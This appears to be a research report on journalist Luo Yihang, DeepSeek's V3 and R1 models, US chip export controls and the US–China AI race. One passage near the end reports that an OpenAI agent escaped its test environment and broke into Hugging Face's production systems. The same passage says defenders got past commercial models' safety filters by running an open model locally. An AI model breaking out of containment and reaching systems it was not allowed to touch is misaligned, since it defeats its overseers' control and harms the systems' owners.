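# Luo Yihang on DeepSeek, US chip export controls and the US–China AI race

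## Luo Yihang's work and the state of the AI race before DeepSeek's breakthrough

Luo Yihang (骆轶航), who goes by Thomas Luo in English, is a Chinese technology journalist and a co-founder of PingWest (品玩), a media company that covers the technology industries of China and Silicon Valley. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, their rivalry has centred on who trains the most capable AI models, who can buy the chips to train them, and whether Chinese companies are catching up. A limited search found no signed article, interview or podcast in which Luo discusses Chinese AI labs, Silicon Valley or chips between ChatGPT's release and December 2024. The arguments from those two years therefore come from founders, analysts and other journalists, whose views are not necessarily his.

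### Luo's career and where his views might appear

The Org's *Thomas Luo*, an undated profile on a website of company organisation charts, outlines Luo's career. He studied comparative literature at Tsinghua University in Beijing from 1999 to 2003. He reported for two Chinese business magazines, CBNweekly and Global Entrepreneur, and worked as an account executive at Text 100, a public relations agency. At Global Entrepreneur he also managed the technology reporters, interviewed senior executives and wrote long pieces on them and on the mobile internet. CBNweekly made him its Silicon Valley representative, a job that combined reporting with connecting entrepreneurs and investors from the two regions. He then co-founded PingWest and became its chief executive.

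The profile cites no sources and gives no years for any of the jobs, so it provides only an outline of his career. Still, it suggests his strengths and limits as a source. Luo is a reporter and editor who has spent years around founders and investors on both sides of the Pacific. He is not an engineer, so he would depend on others for technical questions such as how much computing a training run needs. He also runs a company that connects China with Silicon Valley, which gives him good contacts and a commercial interest in the subject.

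The Org lists only the English name. It probably refers to 骆轶航, because the surname and the post, co-founder of PingWest, both match. A page showing both names together would confirm this.

His columns are harder to place. They may appear in Silicon Star (硅星人), a Chinese-language technology publication associated with PingWest, but nothing found so far puts his byline on 硅星人Pro or 硅基立场, two accounts that might carry them on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, where accounts can send articles to subscribers. ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide* lists 硅星人Pro's main subjects as large models, the efficient use of computing power, costs and the global AI race, with regular pieces on ageism and job anxiety in the industry. The entry, by a contributor named Afra, mentions neither Luo nor PingWest, though a column on chips and Chinese labs would fit those subjects.

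The byline matters because PingWest and its sister titles publish a great deal that Luo did not write. A signed column in the original Chinese is the best evidence of his opinion because it fixes the wording and the date. A recorded interview or podcast is nearly as good, though people speculate more freely aloud than in print, and an edited transcript can leave out their hedges. Unsigned articles are evidence of what the company chose to publish, but Luo, as chief executive, need not agree with everything his staff write. Afra also finds the tone of 硅星人Pro sometimes sarcastic, and readers of a translation can easily mistake sarcasm for sincere opinion.

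Republished copies need checking too. Zilan Qian compared her ChinaTalk article on AI companions with the Chinese version published by the business site 36Kr. The translator had removed her comparison of American and Chinese regulation, her section on Beijing's worries about the birth rate, and a passage on a Chinese app as a possible national security threat to the United States. "Great Firewall" had become "Great Wall". Qian attributed the cuts partly to politics and partly to length. Her article was translated from English, whereas a columnist in China would be writing with the censor in mind from the first draft. So if a Chinese column on the AI race leaves out Beijing's policies, the omission is poor evidence of what its writer thinks about them.

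### What the chip rules restricted

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training sets their values. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a stretch of text, the software measures the error, and every parameter shifts slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Nearly all of this is multiplication of large grids of numbers, which an AI chip does thousands at a time. "Compute" is the usual word for the computing power available to train and run models, and a rule of thumb gives the amount that training takes:

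training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The H100, a top Nvidia chip of 2023, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so one chip would need about 95 years. A thousand of them would finish in five weeks if they could share their results quickly enough. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data at every step, and they do no useful work while they wait for each other. A chip's value for training therefore depends heavily on both how fast it calculates and how fast it passes data to other chips.

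The US Commerce Department built its first AI chip rules around those two properties, and issued them on 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Sellers needed a licence, which would probably be refused, to send China any chip that reached both of two limits. The first was a calculation score of 4,800, found by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, scored 4,992 and transferred exactly 600, so the rules only just covered it. The H100 was well over both limits, with about three times the A100's score and a transfer rate of 900. The same package restricted sales of equipment for making advanced chips, to keep China from building its own.

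The export controls covered only chips that exceeded the limits on both calculation speed and data transfer rate, so Nvidia could comply by lowering one. It made the H800, which kept the H100's speed at AI calculations but cut the transfer rate to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia was selling it to Chinese customers by March 2023.

The effect of the slower links depends on how much of each training step is spent exchanging data. Suppose a step on H100s takes 8 milliseconds of calculation and 2 of exchange. On H800s the exchange would take 4.5 milliseconds, so the whole step would take 12.5 instead of 10. That is a quarter slower, which is annoying and expensive but far from a ban. Good engineers can also recover much of the loss by having the chips exchange one set of results while they calculate the next.

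The US government closed this loophole on 17 October 2023. The new rules no longer used a chip's transfer rate as a criterion and instead limited its calculation score. They also limited performance relative to chip area, so that designers could not avoid the restrictions by making smaller chips and selling more of them. The H800's score was more than three times the limit. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the H100's score.

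For roughly seven months of 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy a chip that calculated as fast as the best American one, and the chips they bought stayed in their data centres after the sales had to stop. Kai-Fu Lee's startup 01.AI was one of many Chinese companies that stockpiled AI chips, according to Fortune (2024). It was therefore too early to judge the controls by the models that Chinese labs released in 2023 and 2024, since many of those models could have been trained on hardware bought before the rules covered it.

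### Chinese labs from ChatGPT to the end of 2024

The first Chinese rivals to ChatGPT did not impress the Chinese technology press. In June 2023, TMTPost's *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* said that Chinese models all looked alike and had got no further than launch events, and that only OpenAI could sell general-purpose AI. The headline mocked companies for building models in PowerPoint.

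Regulation explains part of that. Chinese companies needed official approval before they could offer a chatbot to the general public. The first eight approved models, led by Baidu's Ernie Bot, reached the public only in August 2023, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China. The number of approved models later rose to 117, which shows how crowded the market was, though a mediocre model could win approval. MERICS also found many Chinese models competitive on global leaderboards, especially in Chinese-language tasks, which is better evidence of quality. Alibaba alone had invested billions of dollars in at least five of the leading startups while developing its own model, Qwen.

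Qwen was one of several Chinese "open-weight" models, meaning that anyone could download the trained parameters, or weights, and run the model on their own machines, though the training data and code might stay private. People often use "open source" loosely for such models, but the term implies more than downloadable weights. The programmer Simon Willison bases the distinction on the licence. He called Kimi K2, a Chinese model released in 2025, open-weight but "not quite open source" because its developer, Moonshot, had modified a standard open-source licence. For a government trying to control technology, the ability to download a model matters more than its licence, because a company can cut off foreign customers who use its model over the internet but can't take back copies they have downloaded.

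MERICS saw a weakness in many Chinese models' reliance on open-source development frameworks, and warned that rivalry with the United States could still disrupt China's progress. But software that is already public is much harder to withhold than Nvidia chips, which customs officers can stop at the border.

01.AI reached a valuation of $1 billion within eight months on the strength of an open model that beat Silicon Valley rivals on several measures. In May 2024 it released a chatbot, Wanzhi, and Yi-Large, a bigger, proprietary model that it rented to businesses. Yi-Large cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Lee, who had earlier run Google's business in China, still thought the country was waiting for its ChatGPT moment. Yi-Large's low prices don't disprove his view, since they could mean either that the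 model was cheap to run or that 01.AI was spending investors' money to win customers.

The sharpest disagreement was over model size. The Star's *Chinese AI can benefit from bigger models, more data, says startup founder* (2024) reported that Jiang Daxin, a Microsoft veteran who founded the Shanghai startup Stepfun, argued for bigger models at an event in July 2024. He based his case on "scaling laws", the finding that a model's errors fall predictably as its parameters, training text and compute grow. Jiang expected models to eventually reach hundreds of trillions of parameters.

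Under a widely used recipe from 2022, training text should grow in step with the model, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the text and a hundred times the compute. A model of 100 trillion parameters, the bottom of Jiang's range, would need a million times the compute of the 100-billion-parameter example above. No Chinese or American company could buy that much compute in 2024, but American companies could keep ordering the best chips.

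One way to soften this was to use a "mixture-of-experts" model, in which only a small part of the network processes each token, so the number of parameters can grow much faster than the computation required. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time, which cuts the calculation per token to about a thirtieth of what a conventional model of that size would need. A lab short of chips has an obvious reason to work on such techniques, but rivals with more chips can use them too. Nobody could tell from the models available in mid-2024 whether scarcity had made Chinese labs more inventive or merely held them back.

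In September 2024 OpenAI gave Chinese labs a second thing to catch up on when it released o1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Matt Sheehan, in Carnegie Endowment's *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025), credited OpenAI with pioneering the approach.

Few people would have expected the breakthrough to come from DeepSeek. Its competitors knew of it, because it had started a price war among Chinese model providers in May 2024 with a cheap mixture-of-experts model called V2. But Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recalled in *DeepSeek* that China's AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024.

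## DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and the reaction abroad, December 2024 to spring 2025

A search under Luo's Chinese name found no signed article, interview or podcast from December 2024 to spring 2025 in which he explains DeepSeek's success, comments on the American reaction or judges the chip controls. Other people in China did all three. One wrote an angry essay about Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. The essay exists in two English versions, *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* and Coinlive's *Why Anthropic CEO is hostile to DeepSeek and Chinese AI*. Neither names the writer, so the essay shows one Chinese view but is not evidence of Luo's. Others spoke at a closed-door meeting of researchers and investors on 26 January 2025. Much of the argument in China and the United States relied on technical claims about V3 and R1, some of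 which were wrong.

### V3 and the $5.576 million figure

DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou that grew out of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3 as an open-weight model on 26 December 2024. Like V2, V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token.

Most of V3's layers contain 257 small networks, called "experts". One of them processes every token. A router scores the other 256 for each token, the eight with the highest scores process it, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The router learns during training, so nobody decides in advance what an expert specialises in. But it may end up choosing the same few experts, leaving the others untrained and useless. To prevent this, DeepSeek's engineers slightly lowered an expert's score when it received too many tokens and raised it when it received too few.

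The experts sit on different chips, so tokens constantly move between chips. This traffic is a burden on any cluster, and a heavier one on H800s because their links are slower. The engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers. They reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data, and scheduled the transfers to run during calculation. They also did most of the multiplication in 8-bit numbers, which the chips handle about twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones.

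V3 also kept a memory-saving design from V2. As a language model writes, it stores numbers for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and in a long conversation these take up a lot of memory. V2's design cut that memory to 5 to 13 percent of what the common design needs, according to the introduction to a Chinese interview with Liang that Schneider and colleagues translated.

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives the training time in chip-hours. The main training run took 2.664 million, an extension to longer texts took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000:

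2.788 million H800 hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

Sceptics called this impossible, but anyone can check it roughly with the rule of thumb for training compute. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and only the 37 billion parameters in use count:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, a normal speed for this kind of chip on a well-run cluster. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported using would have needed 54 days. The hours are therefore believable, and explaining them doesn't require a secret stock of better chips.

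The $2 is an assumed rental price, but DeepSeek did not rent its chips. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, pointed out that the company trained V3 on its own cluster, which it had tuned closely to its software and which cost far more than $5.5 million to assemble. If an H800 cost $30,000, the chips alone came to about $61 million. DeepSeek stated plainly in its report that the $5.5 million also excludes earlier research and experiments. Mowshowitz mainly criticized the people who repeated the figure, because they treated the compute bill for one V3 training run as the whole cost of creating R1.

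### How R1 learned to reason

R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, is V3 with further training that turned it into a reasoning model. The method was reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. DeepSeek used mainly mathematics and coding problems, where a program can check the answer. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and the software gave each one a score relative to the group:

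advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the model writes 16 answers and 4 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. When fewer answers are right, each right one gets a higher score and is reinforced more strongly. Because answers are compared within a group, the lab doesn't need to train a second large model to estimate how good each one is.

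DeepSeek first tried this on V3 with no worked examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. It began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, from the American education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that R1-Zero was more likely to mix languages and write unreadable answers.

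DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand readable worked solutions, then applied reinforcement learning. It next had the model generate new examples, kept the good ones and trained on about 800,000 samples. A last round of reinforcement learning included reward models that stand in for human preferences. The writer of the essay on Amodei praised DeepSeek for freeing reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that is fair only for R1-Zero, not for R1, the model people were using.

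The R1 paper compares it with OpenAI's o1, taking o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports:

| Test | Subject | R1 (%) | o1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing bugs in real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | general academic knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
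| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |

*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on five of eleven benchmarks. Some of the wins were tiny, such as R1's lead on the 2024 AIME, which amounts to less than a fifth of one question out of 30. R1 could fairly be described as about as good as o1 at mathematics and code, and worse at remembering facts. That was still remarkable, because DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $60. Anyone could also download R1, under a licence that allowed commercial use.

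DeepSeek released six smaller models with R1, four built on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Llama, from the American company Meta. It made them by distillation, training them on R1's outputs. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on the AIME after distillation, but only 47.0 percent when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly. Distilling a strong model was evidently much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, which helps explain why OpenAI worried about others distilling its models.

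### The reaction in markets and in Washington

V3's report, including its cost figure, had been public for a month before investors noticed it, within a week of R1's release. DW's Chinese-language article *苹果应用商店下载量超越ChatGPT，DeepSeek究竟何方神圣？* (2025) reported on 27 January that DeepSeek's free iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's download chart. American technology shares fell sharply the same day. Charles Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, puts Nvidia's loss at $589 billion, about a sixth of its market value. The shares regained part of that the next day.

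Investors seem to have reasoned that if a first-rate model costs $6 million to train, the world needs fewer chips. But that figure is the cost of one training run, which is only part of a lab's budget. People also usually use more of a product when it gets cheaper, and a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers needs a lot of compute to run.

The most common comparison was to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 alarmed the United States. A common saying in the industry is that America takes ideas from zero to one and China takes them from one to a hundred. The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) argued that DeepSeek had broken this pattern by matching the leading American models with a tiny fraction of the chips. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the British defence institute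 RUSI, disagreed that this was a turning point.

RUSI's view is more convincing. Sputnik was the first satellite, whereas R1 came four months after o1 and roughly equalled it. If anything, R1 fits the old saying, since OpenAI had gone from zero to one on reasoning models and DeepSeek made them cheap and freely available. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, credited DeepSeek with independently finding some of the core ideas behind o1. The essay on Amodei presented this as an admission that R1 was an original breakthrough, but DeepSeek could have found those ideas independently and still have found them after OpenAI.

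American policymakers still had reason to be shaken. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) described a swing from extreme confidence to self-doubt in a single week. The Commerce Department published its AI Diffusion Framework, a plan to control how many advanced chips most countries could buy, on 13 January, and DeepSeek released R1 a week later. The computer scientist Andrew Ng was calmer. He wrote in *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week* that the excitement had made people notice two trends that had long been visible. China was catching up in generative AI, and open-weight models were turning foundation models into a commodity. Chinese newspapers were less restrained. Schneider and colleagues quote China Daily on a "historical moment" and a Daily Economic News headline about Silicon Valley's shock.

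OpenAI told the Financial Times at the end of January that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. OpenAI's terms of use forbid this when the aim is to build a competitor. The accusation was plausible but hard to assess, because OpenAI published no evidence. Distilling OpenAI's models could not fully explain R1, because OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users. A rival could copy o1's answers and summaries, but not the long reasoning that a distilled reasoning model learns from.

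By March OpenAI had shifted its case against DeepSeek from terms of use to national security. Chris Lehane (2025), its vice president of global affairs, sent the White House science office proposals for the government's AI Action Plan that called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* read the proposals as a request to ban DeepSeek's use in government, the military and the intelligence services. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*, OpenAI was concerned that Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to hand over user data and that the Communist Party could compel it to cause harm.

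The worry about data makes sense for DeepSeek's app, which sends what people type to the company's servers, but little sense for an open-weight copy of R1 on an American company's own machines, which need not send anything to China. Someone could still have trained hidden behaviour into the weights, which is a real risk and a reason to test the model. "State-subsidized" is a strong phrase for a lab whose known money came from a hedge fund. Anthropic's own submission raised the more specific problem that R1 answered most questions about biological weapons even when the person asking made a malicious purpose clear.

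A US House science subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive" on 8 April 2025. Witnesses included Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

### Did the chip controls fail?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued within days of the crash that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. Engineers who cannot buy more compute learn to use less of it, while American chipmakers lose sales. Hotham (2025) reported the same suspicion for the news agency AFP in *DeepSeek's 'Sputnik moment' exposes holes in US chip curbs*.

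V3 offers some support for this. DeepSeek reserved a seventh of each chip's processing units for moving data, which a lab would do only if the links between chips were a serious problem. But most of V3's savings would appeal to a lab with any number of chips, and Google's researchers had worked on mixtures of experts years earlier, without restrictions on their hardware. Liang also had a reason to work on efficiency whatever the chip rules were. In July 2024 he told the Chinese outlet Waves that Chinese labs might need four times the compute of the best foreign ones for the same result, with half of the gap coming from model design and training and half from data.

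In the same interview, Liang said that the bans on shipping advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. This counts against the view that the controls helped DeepSeek. He might have exaggerated to win sympathy or official support, but he gave the interview months before DeepSeek drew worldwide attention, and what he said fits a company that had a rich parent but could not legally buy the chips it wanted.

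The other defence of the controls is that they had barely begun to take effect. When Liang went into AI research, he took 10,000 Nvidia chips with him, according to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. These were A100s that High-Flyer had bought before the October 2022 rules. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* found evidence that DeepSeek did train on H800s, so V3 shows the gap in the first rules but offers little evidence about the later rules that closed it.

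Even if DeepSeek bought its chips legally, it may have broken US rules by putting too many of them in one machine. *The H20 Problem*, a paper by the Washington think tank IFP arguing against sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, says that DeepSeek's supercomputer for V3 probably breached a separate restriction on using American chips in very large machines. IFP was campaigning for tighter controls and does not treat the breach as established. If IFP is right, some of what looked like a gap in the law was a failure to enforce it.

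Amodei made the fullest case for the controls in an essay that appeared two days after the crash. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* records that he accepted DeepSeek had nearly matched American frontier models in some respects at lower cost, and concluded that the controls mattered even more than they had a week earlier. He reasoned that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls every year, perhaps fourfold, and that V3 was roughly where the trend would put it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best-known model at the time, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. He argued that labs spend such savings on better models because those are worth more. The next stage would take millions of chips, so whoever could buy that many would lead, and an efficient Chinese lab that had them would be a much more serious rival than a wasteful one.

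The Chinese essay accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by playing down the threat from DeepSeek and then demanding stricter controls because of it, and by repeating a rumour that DeepSeek had 50,000 restricted chips while insisting that the controls worked. Neither is quite a contradiction. A company can pose no great threat today but a large one with a hundred times the hardware, and controls can leak tens of thousands of chips while still holding back millions. The essay also says that Amodei used the rumour to dispute the $6 million figure, but he used it to estimate DeepSeek's total spending as a company and warned that it might not be true.

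The writer is stronger on motive. Anthropic had no reasoning model on sale in January 2025 and charged high prices, so Amodei had good commercial reasons to belittle R1. In the longer Coinlive version, the writer adds that Amodei wanted American government contracts and needed to look tough on China, but concedes that he had called for tighter controls before. Amodei may have had those motives, but his earlier calls make opportunism a weaker explanation. The writer also guessed correctly that Anthropic would build reasoning into its main model instead of selling a separate one, as it did in February with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

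According to the essay, two national styles of AI lie behind the quarrel, an American one based on brute computing power and a Chinese one based on clever algorithms. The people at the closed-door meeting drew a less sharp distinction. Shixiang, a venture capital firm spun out of Sequoia China, hosted the event. Schneider and colleagues, who translated notes from it, counted dozens of researchers, investors and industry insiders. The Low Down's *Why Big Techs Didn't Use the DeepSeek Approach*, a second English version of the notes, reports that more than ten people attended on a Sunday afternoon. Either way the group was small, and the notes do not identify who held which opinion.

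They admired Liang, who they thought knew far more about the technology than OpenAI's Sam Altman, and said DeepSeek had earned its good reputation by being first to release its own versions of ideas like mixture-of-experts and o1. They dismissed the rumour that it had 50,000 chips and guessed that it had the 10,000 old A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s, which is consistent with the 2,048 H800s in the V3 report. But they saw limited resources as DeepSeek's biggest challenge, and thought its team might do even better with another 100,000 chips. Schneider and colleagues similarly suggested that a partnership with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could give DeepSeek's researchers orders of magnitude more compute.

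The participants also had an explanation for DeepSeek's low costs that did not depend on scarcity or national style. They estimated that a lab that follows needs only about a tenth of the compute of the lab that goes first, because the first lab has to run all the experiments that fail. Once o1 existed, everyone knew that a model could learn to reason at length and that the effort was worthwhile. If the participants were right, R1's low cost is little guide to what a Chinese lab would have to spend to get ahead of OpenAI, and a shortage of chips would hurt most in trying to get ahead.

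## Open-weight models, new controls and the gap with Silicon Valley, from spring 2025 to December 2026

Searches found no signed article, interview or podcast since spring 2025 in which Luo explains why Chinese labs release open weights, or judges whether American policy is slowing them or whether China is catching up, so no change in his position can be traced. He has stayed close to the subject, though. 硅星人's *关于 RSI，AI 的自我进化，先发生在哪里?* (2026) is an invitation to a small closed-door discussion in Beijing on 2 December. It lists him as the host and as founder and chief executive of Silicon Star, confirming his link with that publication. The topic was self-improving AI, and whether its gains come from software that rewrites its own tools and memory or from further training on experience. The invitation contains only questions, not his answers.

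### Why Chinese labs give their models away

Chinese labs kept publishing weights after R1, and their models got larger. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2 a year earlier. The same month, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion. DeepSeek fully released V4 Pro on 13 August, according to 网易科技's *从DeepSeek、Kimi到“黄仁勋联盟* (2026). By then, Zhipu, a Beijing lab, had reached version 5.2 of its open GLM series.

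In *为什么美国做不出顶尖开源模型？*, written for the Chinese technology site GeekPark, 宇航猿 (2026) explains why American labs would find this hard to copy. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and newer models make it obsolete within 12 to 24 months, so the lab has to earn the money back quickly by charging for access. Customers who can download the weights don't have to pay for that access. Volunteers can't do the work as they did for the Linux operating system, because writing code takes people and time, while training takes hundreds of thousands of chips for months.

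Chinese labs have to pay for training too. They probably give their models away partly because foreign companies that would avoid a Chinese online service may still run a downloaded model. Outsiders also improve the models they use. *Two Loops*, a paper by Luong (2026) for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, described a loop in which wide adoption leads to faster improvement and then to more adoption. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng sees no irreplaceable advantage in keeping models closed and expects openness to bring quicker feedback, according to 吕 (2026), in *硅谷推翻“闭源安全叙事”，2.8万亿参数中国大模型重构AI开放秩序*, an article for the financial news outlet Yicai. Alibaba also has a simpler motive, since it sells cloud computing and people who build on Qwen need somewhere to run it.

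Scarce chips may be another reason. 许 (2026) reported in *最像DeepSeek的Kimi K3，没有复制关键一击* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after announcing K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. A lab in that position loses little by letting other people run the model on their own chips. It also keeps plenty of potential customers, because few companies can run K3 themselves. According to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, the weights take up 5.56 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so storing them requires 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing them to 4 bits would cut that to 18 chips, still far more than most companies own.

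These reasons can change. At the end of March 2026, Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Plus only as an online service, without downloadable weights. Releasing weights looks more like a commercial decision that each company makes for each model than a national policy.

### Use outside China

Developers who adapt open models now mostly start from Chinese ones. Qwen's share of new fine-tuned versions of open models (copies trained further for a particular job) rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Two partners at the American venture firm Sequoia Capital used these figures in an essay that 虎嗅's *从1%到69%，美国AI对中国开源模型的依赖有多深？* (2026) summarised for Chinese readers. The article's opening summary describes the 69 percent as a share of American fine-tuned versions, but the body does not limit the figure to American ones.

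Luong counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and 宇航猿 put the Chinese share of downloads there at 41 percent. These numbers measure developers' interest better than they measure business. A derived model may be a student's weekend project, and one company's automated systems can download the same weights thousands of times.

Traffic figures are better evidence. 吕 reported figures for late July 2026 from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of competing models. The Chinese models in its top ten had processed 108.73 trillion tokens and the American ones 24.67 trillion. Chinese models' share of the tokens used by American companies on the marketplace had risen from under 10 percent in early 2025 to about 60 percent. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) also reported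 that companies were moving to cheaper Chinese models before K3 appeared.

But OpenRouter mostly serves independent developers and smaller firms. Large companies tend to buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, and these figures exclude that traffic. Token counts also don't measure revenue. If Chinese models' tokens cost a tenth as much on average, four times the traffic would bring in less than half as much money.

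An incident in July 2026 supports the case for open weights more strongly than any of the market figures. During a security test, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's staff then asked commercial American models to analyse more than 17,000 log entries from the attack, but safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on their own hardware instead. *记者手记丨中国AI模型促使美国业界更重视开源生态* (吴, 2026), a dispatch for the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Nvidia cited the episode as proof that defenders need open frontier models. Nvidia has a point, but a capable American open-weight model would have worked just as well, and an attacker can also run GLM-5.2 without filters.

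### American policy on chips

The first tightening of export controls after R1 covered the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 rules. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that H20 exports to China would need its approval indefinitely, according to RFA's *US hits China with export restrictions on chips used for DeepSeek* (2025). IFP put the pending orders at more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, for buyers including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

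The H20 was poor for training but good for running finished models. To write one token, a chip has to read every parameter in use from its memory, and for a single user this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, which take up 37 gigabytes at 8 bits each. An H20 reads about 4 terabytes a second and could read them in 9 milliseconds, while an H100, which calculates more than six times as fast, would take 11 milliseconds.

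Losing the H20 therefore threatened Chinese companies' ability to serve their users, especially with reasoning models. In June 2025, *DeepSeek's Progress Stalled by U.S. Export Controls* (Liu and Osawa, 2025) reported that employees of large Chinese cloud providers expected the chip shortage to slow the adoption of R2, the planned successor to R1. This is some of the most direct evidence that the controls were hurting Chinese companies, because it came from people who had to find the chips.

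In July 2025 the US government changed its mind and told Nvidia that it would license H20 sales. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. On 8 December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government, and the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory, and its links to other chips are well over the speed limit in the 2022 rules. Meanwhile, Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20.

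US controls on chip exports to China tightened until the spring of 2025 and then eased considerably, although Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, stayed off limits. This easing doesn't fit a common Chinese account of American policy. The introduction to Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong, describes almost a decade of pressure that only intensified.

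DeepSeek may have obtained Blackwell chips anyway. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on them, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and would remove technical traces of the chips before release. The official would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "expansive use of export controls", according to a Deccan Herald article with the same title. The official's claim is weak ground for a conclusion because it is anonymous and came without evidence. If it is true, the model shows very little about what DeepSeek could do without banned chips.

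The smuggling cases at least make the claim plausible. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two associates with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China through a front company. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that the case extended to Taiwan, where investigators searched 12 places in May and detained three people over forged documents. In the autumn US authorities arrested Greg Lui, whom they accuse of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore (Popa, 2026, *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*).

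These are charges, and prosecutors may be overstating the amounts. Smuggling on the alleged scale could transform a single lab but not equip the whole Chinese industry. At perhaps $350,000 for an eight-chip server, $2.5 billion would buy about 57,000 chips. That is 28 times the number DeepSeek reported using for V3, but only about 4 percent of the H20s that Chinese companies had on order.

### Action against the models, and the distillation dispute

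By the summer of 2026, Washington was debating AI models as well as chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, expressed concern about Chinese distillation of American models, according to 虎嗅's *美国AI“开源”转向，背后是一场应对中国崛起的“双轨竞争* (2026). Guancha.cn mentions reports that the administration had considered banning Chinese models outright.

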